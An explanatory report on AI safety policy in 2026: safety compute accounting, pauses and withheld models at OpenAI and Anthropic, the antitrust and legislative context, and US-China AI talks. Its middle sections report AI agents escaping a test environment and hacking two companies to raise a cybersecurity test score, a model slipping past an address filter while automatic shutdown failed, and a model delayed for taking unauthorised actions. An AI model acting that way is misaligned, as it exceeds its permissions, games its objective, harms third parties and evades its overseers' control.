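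The US National Science Foundation started a pilot of the National AI Research Resource in January 2024. The pilot gives academics time on government computers and computers that companies donate. Safe and trustworthy AI was an early priority, alongside health and the environment.

### Why the share is hard to define

Even a company that wanted to publish its safety share would have trouble calculating it. Training a model to follow instructions and avoid false statements makes it safer, but customers also pay for those qualities. Research on a model's internal workings may help engineers detect deception or improve performance. A program that watches AI agents for dangerous behaviour runs while the agents serve users, so an accountant would probably not count it as research.

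An imaginary company has 1,000 units of compute, 500 for research and development and 500 for serving users. All the numbers here are illustrative. It uses 10 units for safety research with no obvious commercial value, 5 for dangerous-capability tests, 40 for training its models to avoid harmful or false answers, and 25 for filters and monitors that run while people use its products.

| What the company counts as safety | Units | Share of all compute | Share of research and development |
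|---|---|---|---|
| Safety research only | 10 | 1% | 2% |
| Research and tests | 15 | 1.5% | 3% |
| Research, tests and training | 55 | 5.5% | 11% |
| All of these plus filters and monitors | 80 | 8% | – |

The company could truthfully report a safety share anywhere from 1 to 11 percent without reassigning any chips. It could also change the share by redefining its total. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* notes that cloud partners such as Microsoft and Amazon serve some developers' models from their own data centres, and that the developer may be unable to move that capacity to research. Including that capacity would add roughly 25 percent to OpenAI's total and reduce a 10 percent safety share to 8 percent.

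The most useful number for judging how a company uses its lead is how much it gives up to be careful. Suppose the imaginary company would do 30 of the 40 units of training anyway to please customers, and run 15 of the 25 units of filters and monitors to protect its business. It then gives up 10 + 5 + 10 + 10 = 35 units, or 3.5 percent, to be careful. Outsiders cannot easily calculate this number, because they would have to know what the company would have done if it cared only about profit.

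A company could avoid much of this difficulty by promising a named team a fixed number of chip-hours each quarter and letting an auditor check the records. The company would still have to decide what the team should work on, and more chip-hours would help only if the team had enough researchers and good ideas. Some precautions, such as delaying a release so that outsiders can test the model, take time but hardly any compute, so no share of chips would reflect them.

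## Companies that slowed training or held back models in 2026

In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both withheld finished models and postponed training new ones. Most of these delays lasted between 11 days and six weeks, and the companies meanwhile kept doing other research.

### A model for defenders, and a break-in

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but did not put it on general sale, because it was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic gave it to technology and security companies and to maintainers of widely used programs, so that they could repair flaws before attackers had similar tools. This gave defenders a specific task to do during the delay, whereas holding back GPT-2 in 2019 had mostly given researchers time to study misuse.

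Anthropic restricted the model's release but continued its research. According to Fudan University, Anthropic reported that the then unreleased model had achieved a 52-fold speed-up in a code optimisation test. A model that good at improving code can help its developer build the next model before customers have access to the first. Anthropic used such results to argue that leading laboratories needed a way to slow or pause frontier training together.

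In June, President Trump took a milder step, signing an executive order that encourages developers to give the government and some operators of critical infrastructure 30 days' access to advanced models before release. Earlier drafts had set 90 days, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026).

On 21 July OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped from a locked test environment, reached the internet and broken into at least two companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs. The agents were trying to get a higher score on a cybersecurity test, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The attack hurt nobody and did little economic damage. But Sam Altman said the attack had forced OpenAI to pause its training, and that companies might have to "pace the rate of AI development"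 so that society could adapt.

### The July letter

A week later, on 28 July, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to help build the tools needed to slow AI development if that ever became necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*), but they didn't ask anyone to slow down yet. The signers were worried about automated AI research, which they said the leading companies "could be close to" (quoted in Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*).

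*Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), a copy of the list of signers made on the first day, has 1,134 entries, 267 of them anonymous. By 2 August there were 1,324 signers (Willison, 2026). They included Dario Amodei and two of Anthropic's other founders, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and Ilya Sutskever, who had led OpenAI's superalignment team. Employees of Google, Meta and smaller companies such as Thinking Machines also signed (SiliconANGLE, *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development*, 2026). OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement.

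Critics accused the signers of seeking regulation that would protect their employers, of showing off their virtue, and of being naive about China. They also asked why the industry needed Washington to stop work it could stop itself. The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) found some merit in all of these criticisms. On the last point, the statement says that companies face "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". This is a reasonable answer from an engineer, who cannot stop a company, but it is less convincing from Amodei because he runs one.

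### OpenAI's pauses

On 18 August OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and learns from the attempts that succeed. The company tightened its security and kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold. It also moved resources towards safety, according to *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026).

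By early September Altman was talking to staff about a voluntary pause with rival companies. At about the same time, OpenAI stopped accepting new customers for its $200 ChatGPT Pro subscription because demand for its Astra model was straining its computers (Siddiqui, 2026, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*). When computing power is that scarce, a company can often use chips freed by a training pause to serve customers, so it loses less by pausing than it seems to. There is no evidence that OpenAI paused for this reason.

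On 20 September another model escaped containment when it found a gap in the filter on internet addresses and used it to query an outside chatbot for help with a research question. The monitoring system raised an alarm within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown failed, and the model ran for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026).

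OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models, and stopped running them with tools. It says the pause lasted from 20 September to 1 October, although it announced the pause several days after the escape. It used the time to repair its safeguards and attack them in tests. It also abandoned the training run of the model that had escaped, and planned a new run with better alignment (training a model to behave as its developers intend). Abandoning the partly trained model was probably a bigger loss than the 11-day pause.

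On 28 September OpenAI also delayed a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra. The new version was more persistent at completing tasks, and OpenAI worried that it would do things nobody had authorised. Saachi Jain, who leads OpenAI's safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*).

Some of the changes outlasted the pause. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, describes training the company's frontier models without live internet access and being able to cut off a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to document the safety of a frontier reinforcement learning run before continuing it. OpenAI calls full safety cases, the evidence-based arguments that aviation and nuclear power use, an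 "aspirational north star", and does not expect to produce equally rigorous ones for AI soon.

These companies paused mainly to fix problems. A company whose models break into other people's computers has legal and commercial reasons to stop, even if it cares nothing for its rivals' safety. OpenAI did not wait until it was comfortably ahead and then give up part of its lead to be cautious. Still, it chose to stop training when it could have patched the gap in its filter while training continued. It expects to "hit pause" again, according to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*.

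### Amodei's plan and the White House accord

On 12 September, between OpenAI's two pauses, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposed slowing the whole field for two reasons. AI had been improving much faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its successors, and Amodei thought that within 6 to 12 months a group of agents as badly behaved as OpenAI's, but more capable, might take over much of the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

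His plan had three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators, such as METR, ongoing access like an employee's, so that they can check its training as well as its finished models.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to how fast capabilities grow, with government help where the law requires it.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, with due attention to how anyone would verify compliance.

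Anthropic committed only to the first step, and has since begun working with such evaluators. Amodei used "pacing" to mean that companies should take long enough to align and safeguard their models, and that outsiders should confirm they had done so. He did not want training to halt. He thought a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much about dangerous behaviour from them. He believed researchers could learn a great deal from current models, so an extra year or two would now be useful.

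Altman, Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis agreed publicly on the same day. President Trump rejected the calls for regulation and described efforts to limit AI as part of a "conspiracy".

On 29 September Trump nevertheless brought the companies to the White House to sign an accord on what he now called "Super Intelligence". Google, Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI, Musk's xAI and the chip designer Nvidia took part, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026). They promised internal controls on frontier models, independent audits and board oversight. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) reports that the accord was "morally binding". Kanchwala's *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* (2026) points out that it created no legal rules, although the White House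 was considering whether to give it legal force.

These promises don't require any company to slow down. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarised the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." At the same event, Trump backed building more data centres, according to TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026). The accord may still help later, because an auditor already inside a company could check a promise to delay, which outsiders cannot do now.

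### Anthropic's six weeks

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from an enormous amount of text and other data. Anthropic wanted the time to protect the model's weights from theft and improve its alignment. Amodei attributed the delay to a higher standard of safety and denied that any incident had caused it. If progress is still unsatisfactory in January, the company will wait longer.

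Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from building and running frontier models to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, after moving dozens earlier in the year. According to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026), the company had paused general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved, and limited its own staff's use of one model until it had done more tests.

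Anthropic kept selling its existing models, the newest of which it had released on 9 November. It also continued smaller-scale research, which Amodei expected to "make up some (but far from all) of the delay".

The last measure addresses a problem that Mythos Preview raised in the spring, that a model can speed up research before any customer sees it. As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it to make future models more capable. Amodei would like Congress to require every frontier company to wait 60 to 90 days at first, and to let an agency lengthen the period.

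### What the delays amount to

Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. The table compares each delay with both leads, with "a few months" counted as three.

| Step | Length | Share of a 3-month lead over American rivals | Share of a 6–12 month lead over China |
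|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's August pause | 14 days | 15% | 4–8% |
| OpenAI's September pause | 11 days | 12% | 3–6% |
| Anthropic's pretraining delay | 42 days | 46% | 12–23% |
| Anthropic's wait, for each new model | 14 days | 15% | 4–8% |

By this measure, Anthropic is giving up almost half of a typical lead over its American rivals. But the table counts calendar days, as if all work at the company had stopped.

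Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, reports that in the AI Futures Project's model, the pretraining delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland thinks this is slightly too low. The estimate is so small mainly because it assumes that Anthropic's other research continues. If researchers spend six weeks improving their methods, the run that starts in January will be better than the one they would have started in November. On these figures, Anthropic would recover well over 90 percent of the lost time.

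That sounds very different from "far from all", but Amodei and Lifland may be measuring different things. A particular model could arrive several weeks late without much delaying the dangerous capabilities, which might appear only in a later model.

In the model, the 14-day wait has a larger effect than the six-week delay, even though it is shorter. If Anthropic kept to the wait throughout the period in which AI increasingly builds AI, it would postpone full automation of AI research by a median of about two weeks, and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. Each new model would start speeding up research two weeks late, so the following model would also come later, and the delays would accumulate.

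Lifland estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the first milestone by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. Each day of waiting would therefore delay the first milestone by roughly a day and the second by nearly two. The estimates rest on the generous assumption that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. A company that had to wait only after major new models could keep upgrading the old ones in between. The estimates are medians of very wide distributions, and Lifland stresses their uncertainty.

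A two-week delay by Anthropic alone doesn't delay the field by two weeks if a rival is level with Anthropic, because the rival may reach the milestone first.

### Too small, or too convenient?

Lifland supports the waiting period but thinks the programme as a whole falls far short. The AI Futures Project thinks that reducing the risk to a very low level would take many years of slower development, longer than the American lead over China, and so would probably need an international agreement. The group favours pausing AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that the United States is serious, and then trying hard to negotiate. Research would resume only if the negotiations failed, and then as slowly as possible without losing to China.

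Amodei rejects a pause as "infeasible and undesirable" because he does not want authoritarian states to build advanced AI first, expects great benefits from it, and thinks companies can build it safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. The disagreement is mostly about how hard the technical problem is. Weeks and months matter if a year or two of work on current models would make the next ones safe, but Anthropic's six weeks make little difference if the work needs a decade.

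Other critics doubt that the delay is real. In response to *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, one reader asked whether Anthropic had simply finished pretraining one set of models and was now using its chips for the later stages of training, as already planned. Another replied that an insider would expose such a public lie. The first reader's explanation is quite possible, and it would not require Amodei to have lied, since a delay disrupts a company least when its computers have other work to do. Anthropic's embedded evaluators could help settle the matter by checking when the company had planned to start the run and what its chips did instead. The transfer of more than 100 people is harder to explain as scheduling.

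Lotz (2026) noted in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the announcement also came less than two weeks after Anthropic's shares began trading. That timing supports either reading, because a company with new shareholders has a reason to look responsible and a reason not to delay its next product.

In September, Fortune (2026) described OpenAI and Anthropic as competing to look the most concerned about safety, without slowing so much that customers left for a more capable rival. That description partly fits the strategy Amodei calls a "Race to the Top", in which good practices attract employees and customers, which pushes other companies to copy them. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices persuaded them. Improving Anthropic's image is part of this strategy, so the benefit to its image does not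 by itself show that the precautions are empty.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, has a better objection. The strategy works best for the company in front, so Anthropic has to race for first place to set an example. Its rivals then copy both its precautions and its speed. If the precautions are not good enough, as Mowshowitz believes, the race speeds up and safety improves little. Amodei answers that Anthropic has often given up part of its lead. The concessions that outsiders can date have mostly lasted weeks, though Anthropic held back the first Claude for months.

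Opponents of regulation suspect a different commercial motive. David Sacks, an investor who has advised Trump on AI, argued in August that a regulator would be "a DMV for AI", referring to the American offices where drivers queue for licences. He said models would have to wait for approval and the United States would fall behind China, which would not adopt the same limits, as Fortune (2026) reported. Amodei answered that critics should spend less time on his company's messaging. He wrote that the fairest complaint was that AI companies had not yet delivered the benefits they had promised.

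A common limit on the pace of AI development would also tend to help the leading companies stay ahead. The chip controls and action against distillation that Anthropic wants would protect its position too. The safety case for such rules could still be right, but Anthropic's support for them is weak evidence that they are good. Delays that leave the company worse off are much better evidence of its motives.

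### What the law allows

Each company may slow down on its own, but a joint slowdown could be illegal. American antitrust law forbids competitors from agreeing to limit competition, and good intentions are a poor defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding was needed to keep buildings safe.

On 18 September, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in a federal court in California, on behalf of subscribers across the country. They argue that the chief executives' public exchange of 12 September was an agreement to slow down, and that slower progress makes subscriptions less valuable. They do not object to a company slowing down on its own, or to companies asking for a law or an exemption. In their complaint, quoted in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal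 agreement* (Huamani, 2026), they say the companies wanted to "substitute collective restraint for individual accountability".

The plaintiffs will need to show that there was an agreement. Several executives praising the same essay may not amount to one, and the companies' later delays differed in timing, length and purpose. But real coordination would require the companies to discuss a schedule, and the suit makes that riskier.

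Amodei had expected the difficulty and asked the government for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI would welcome consistent federal safety requirements but did not need to wait for an exemption to start work. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican who often criticises technology companies, told a hearing there was "no world" in which he would agree to an exemption.

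As a smaller remedy, a company can already describe a plan to the Justice Department, which may reply in a business review letter that it does not intend to challenge the plan. ProMarket notes that the department issued such letters quickly during the Covid pandemic to companies distributing protective equipment. A letter makes government action less likely but does not rule it out, and it would not stop private plaintiffs like these from suing. The White House accord gives no exemption either.

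The main state law in force is California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. It requires large frontier developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents to the state, and it protects whistleblowers. It does not limit how fast companies develop models or require them to pause. Violations carry fines of up to $1 million each, but for companies that spend billions of dollars a year on computing, the fine matters less than the publicity. New York's similar RAISE Act is due to take effect in January 2027.

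Members of Congress have proposed stronger measures, but none is law. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, compared the three main bills in *The strongest AI bills yet* (4 December 2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

| Proposal | What distinguishes it |
|---|---|
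| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Approval before the release of an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside companies, liability for models' unintended actions, and power to limit how fast capabilities grow |

Only the SAFE AI Act would give the government direct power over the pace of development, and most of its measures would take 18 months to start. In September, Amodei estimated that a dangerous swarm of agents could appear before those measures start. Any bill that Congress has not passed by 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

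Amodei wants a federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed, and not to weaken companies' liability for harm. He would let the government block internal training as well as releases. Such a law would apply even to the company that least wants to slow down, and it would remove the antitrust problem because each company would be obeying a rule instead of an agreement with its rivals.

### Could American companies slow down alone?

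A law that bound every American developer would still not cover Chinese ones. Amodei thinks the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions, and he wants Congress to pass bills that would tighten chip controls. But he also wants an extra year or two for safety research, and he puts the American lead at no more than six to 12 months in most cases. An extra year or two would use up that lead unless China also slowed down.

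If Chinese developers depend on learning from American models, a slowdown in those models' progress might slow Chinese progress too, even without an agreement. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google take distillation seriously enough to share information about attempts to copy their models, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026).

If American companies start seven months ahead and halve their speed for a year, they make six months' worth of their usual progress. Nobody has measured how fast Chinese developers progress relative to the usual American speed, but if that ratio is *s*, the lead at the end of the year is 7 + 6 − 12*s* months. The lead stays at seven months if *s* is 0.5, falls to four if *s* is 0.75, and falls to one if *s* is 1.

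Chinese companies' dependence on American models would help least at the start of a slowdown. While Chinese models are seven months behind, these companies can still learn plenty from the American models already on sale, so they could continue at nearly full speed until they had closed most of the gap. The lack of new models to copy would slow them only after that. Their own research would also continue throughout.

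Holding back finished models would affect rivals sooner than a pause in training, because they cannot send questions to a model that is not on sale. Blocking distillation would have a similar effect, and better protection for model weights, one purpose of Anthropic's delay, would make theft harder. The restricted release of Mythos Preview may therefore have done more to preserve the American lead than an equally long pause in training would have. But restricting a release is also expensive, since a developer earns little from a model it keeps from most of its customers.

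American companies can probably delay for weeks without much help from China, since even six weeks is at most a quarter of the lead that Amodei claims. But a slowdown of a year or two would need either much better barriers to copying and chip smuggling or some understanding with Beijing. In September the White House agreed with China to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which is useful but does not limit what either country builds.

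## Talks between the United States and China on AI, 2023–2026

A long American slowdown would be much easier if China slowed down too, but the two governments have not agreed on any such limit. By early December 2026 they had agreed to hold talks on AI risks and set up a channel for warning each other about serious incidents. According to one American official, they had also agreed to keep people involved in major military decisions. The United States did not give up any of its lead to get these agreements.

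### First contacts under Biden

In November 2023 Britain held the first international summit on AI safety, at Bletchley Park. The United States and China signed its declaration, along with 26 other countries and the European Union. The declaration warned that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm" and promised cooperation, but set no limits. Two weeks later President Joe Biden and China's president, Xi Jinping, met in California and agreed that their governments would hold talks on AI.

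The United States and China met only once for these talks, in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The Americans complained about China's misuse of AI and the Chinese about American technology restrictions. They issued no joint statement.

Biden and Xi got further on 16 November 2024, when they met in Peru and affirmed that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments published this commitment, which is still the clearest they have made about AI. But it is not a treaty, and outsiders cannot inspect the software in either country's nuclear command system. The United States had already adopted the same rule in 2022, so it gave up nothing by affirming it with China.

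China has sometimes been more willing than the United States to cooperate on AI. At the Paris summit in February 2025, the first big AI summit after Donald Trump returned to office, China signed the declaration but the United States refused to.

### A dialogue and a channel for incidents

Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026, and he and Xi agreed that their governments would hold formal talks on AI. Fudan University welcomed the meeting for bringing AI into "a more pragmatic framework". CSIS's *Unpacking President Trump’s Visit to China* (2026) argues that Xi wanted to extend the truce in the trade war and hold off new American tariffs and export controls.

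The AI talks began in New York in September, just before Xi's state visit to Washington. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads Trump's economic negotiations with China, met Vice Premier He Lifeng. Bessent wanted to discuss "both open and closed weight models", according to *U.S. open to discuss AI "shared risks" with China, Bessent says* (Curi and Caputo, 2026). Anyone can download China's best models, while the best American ones are closed, so a rule about open models would mostly affect China.

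Both governments published the results of the Washington summit. China's list, in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), includes an AI dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits", a further exchange in November and a communication channel for AI incidents. The White House announced the same things in almost the same words, except that it called the technology "super intelligence", Trump's new name for AI. According to *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026), the White House also said that both leaders had agreed to use this name. The Chinese list, however, calls it AI throughout. The difference hardly matters in itself, but it is a reason to be careful with agreements that only one side has described.

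Neither government has explained what counts as an incident. According to Stan, the United States proposed before the summit that alerts cover incidents that threaten national security. It is unclear whether that would include the July break-in by OpenAI's agents, which did little damage. Berkowitz (2026) writes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it is also unclear what each side would have to tell the other. As of 17 November, the two governments had not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The United States and the Soviet Union were more specific in 1971, when they promised to tell each other about unexplained or unauthorised events that might set off a nuclear weapon.

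The channel has two other problems. First, the US government can pass on a warning only if it knows about the incident, and most incidents start inside private companies. Under California's SB 53, developers report serious incidents to the state, not to the Treasury. Second, an alert reveals to a rival what a model can do and how its developer's security failed, so officials may wait until they are sure the danger has crossed the border, when a warning is much less useful.

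Even a well-designed crisis channel fails if one side does not answer. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defense minister refused a call from the American defense secretary. In September 2026 the two militaries agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible", so they had not yet settled how to handle such calls.

### The understanding on military decisions

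In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release in the next round of talks, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Such an exchange could be useful even without limits on development, because a good test for dangerous behaviour helps any developer that uses it. It is unclear whether the November exchange took place, unless the leaders' own conversation counts.

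Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that humans should be involved in military decisions. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes two versions of the understanding. In one, humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes. In the other, AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions". The first seems to rule out defensive guns that fire automatically at incoming missiles, which navies have used for decades. The second would allow them, and much else, depending on what "major" means.

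China's account is more general. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi calls on both countries to guard against safety risks and ensure AI "always remains under human control". The article does not mention military decisions. Xi's words are compatible with Bessent's but do not confirm that China accepted a rule about the use of force.

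The Shenzhen understanding covers more than the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons, but it is weaker. The earlier statement required human control of a single, well-defined decision, whereas a person can be "involved" in an attack without meaningfully controlling it, for example by taking two minutes to approve a long list of targets. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither side has explained how the arrangement will work. Even if they did, compliance would be hard to check because inspectors would have to study the systems each military uses to choose targets and launch attacks.

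None of the results below is a treaty, and none comes with inspections or penalties.

| Meeting | Result | Can outsiders check it? | In operation by early December 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | Joint warning and a promise to cooperate | Hardly, since it set no limits | Further summits followed |
| Geneva, May 2024 | No joint statement | Nothing to check | No second meeting under Biden |
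| Peru, November 2024 | Human control of nuclear decisions | No | Unknown |
| Beijing, May 2026 | Agreement to hold AI talks | Yes | Talks began in September |
| Washington, September 2026 | Regular dialogue and an incident channel | Only whether officials meet | November exchange and use of the channel unconfirmed |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Human involvement in major military action, according to Bessent | No | Unknown |

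### Bessent's case for talking while ahead

On 23 June Bessent told the Economic Club of New York that China was willing to discuss AI because the United States was in front, "so we have to stay ahead". Seth (2026) reports in *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says* that in the same speech he called China getting ahead the biggest risk from AI, greater than safety problems or lost jobs.

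Someone could accept either claim alone, but together they leave little to negotiate. If the American lead keeps China talking, as Bessent argues, and losing it would be the worst outcome, then the United States should never offer any of it in exchange for a limit on China. In 1921, by contrast, Hughes could offer to scrap American warships in exchange for limits on other navies.

Trump has been even less interested in a bargain. On the day he met Xi in September, he wrote that superintelligence would be a big topic but that "I want to leave it exactly where it is" (The News International, *Trump says Superintelligence will be a 'big topic' with Xi*, 2026). The Straits Times reports that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, supported dialogue but warned that it must not "drift toward global governance".

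Bessent can reasonably argue that rivals can warn each other about accidents without agreeing on how fast to build. Washington and Moscow opened their hotline in 1963, years before they limited any missiles. He made a similar point after Shenzhen, when he said the military understanding had "nothing to do with competition". But if that is true, the understanding is not evidence for his other claim, that staying ahead makes agreement possible. Two evenly matched countries would have the same reasons to keep machines from starting a war.

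### Whether chips were on the table

The United States has not publicly offered to limit the training or release of models, loosen its controls on chips, or concede anything else that matters to its lead. Officials may have discussed more in private, but in public they have tightened restrictions. Days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department announced its restrictions on computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad.

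Chips came up around the talks. Bessent reported that Trump had taken a "very firm line" and that the H200 was still the most advanced chip China could buy with a licence. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) lists AI chips and export controls among the large disputes that remained. The administration had been willing to bargain over chips in 2025, but it sought rare-earth magnets in return rather than any promise about AI.

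A deal over chips would be hard to design because the United States cannot take chips back after delivering them, while China could stop testing its models or admitting evaluators at any time. The H200 is also a poor offer, because Beijing has discouraged Chinese companies from using it at home. Rented computing power would suit a deal better, since Chinese companies want it and a cloud provider can cut off a customer within hours if Beijing breaks its commitments. The new rule requires licences for rentals instead of banning them, so Washington could in principle grant some in return for Chinese commitments on safety, but it has not proposed this.

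### China's position and its distrust

China presents itself as a supporter of international rules for AI. After the Beijing summit, its foreign ministry called the two countries "leading AI powers" that should work together on governance. According to Curi and Caputo, in September it endorsed the "open and inclusive development of AI" but objected to American companies' calls to slow down and warned against "fear-mongering".

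Those two positions look more consistent from Beijing than from San Francisco. The companies asking for a slower pace are ahead, and some of them also want tighter chip controls. If everyone slowed down equally, the Americans would stay ahead and China would give up its chance to overtake them. American officials have said since 2022 that they want the largest possible lead. A Chinese official who believed them would have good reason to suspect that a safety proposal was meant to preserve that lead. The November restrictions, announced in the same week as a summit about stable relations, must have added to that suspicion.

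People on each side believe that the other entered the talks out of weakness. According to Asia Times (2026), Chinese commentators argue that Washington asked for the AI discussions because it feared that China was gaining an advantage, especially after China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries at a conference in Shanghai in July. They expect more American controls and think these will push Chinese companies towards self-sufficiency.

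American officials have complaints too. Bessent says that people are using "dangerous" Chinese models in cyberattacks, and that the best defence is for American laboratories to keep their lead. If each government thinks the other's AI is the main danger, they may find it easier to agree on emergency warnings than on limits.

### Does a lead bring a rival to the table?

Bessent's theory is that a country comes to talks because it is behind. Anthropic similarly predicted in May that safety talks with China would go best if the United States had a large advantage. The opposite theory is that a country will not accept limits that would keep it in second place, and will sign an agreement only when it has nearly caught up. For example, the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan when it had no atomic bomb, but later accepted equal limits on missile defence when it had nearly matched the United States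 in missiles.

The best evidence for Bessent's view is CSIS's judgement that Xi wanted to head off export controls. That motive would be a direct effect of the American lead in chips, since China would have had less to fear from controls without that lead. But Washington tightened the controls anyway, and China may lose interest if the talks bring no relief.

The other theory fits the order of events a little better. The Geneva meeting produced nothing in 2024, while the 2026 summits produced a dialogue and a channel after Chinese models had come much closer on common tests. China's official list also describes the relationship as one of "respect, fairness, and reciprocity", the language of a country that expects equal treatment. The timing is weak evidence, though, because Chinese models have stayed about seven months behind on average since 2023. Other things changed more between 2024 and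 2026, including the American president, the state of the trade war and the ability of AI agents to hack into companies without anyone telling them to.

The talks cannot settle the argument, because both theories are about when a rival accepts limits, and nobody is known to have proposed any. They do show that China will discuss shared dangers while it is behind. The United States could find out whether China would also accept a ceiling on training or an outside test of its models only by proposing one and saying what it would accept itself.

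### The December summit in Miami

Trump and Xi expect to meet for the fourth time in 2026 at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. According to AsiaOne, they still have to complete tariff cuts on about $30 billion of imports in each direction and decide the future of their tariff truce. On AI, they could usefully define what counts as an incident and name the officials who will respond to messages on the channel. Neither step would reduce the United States' lead or require China to slow down.
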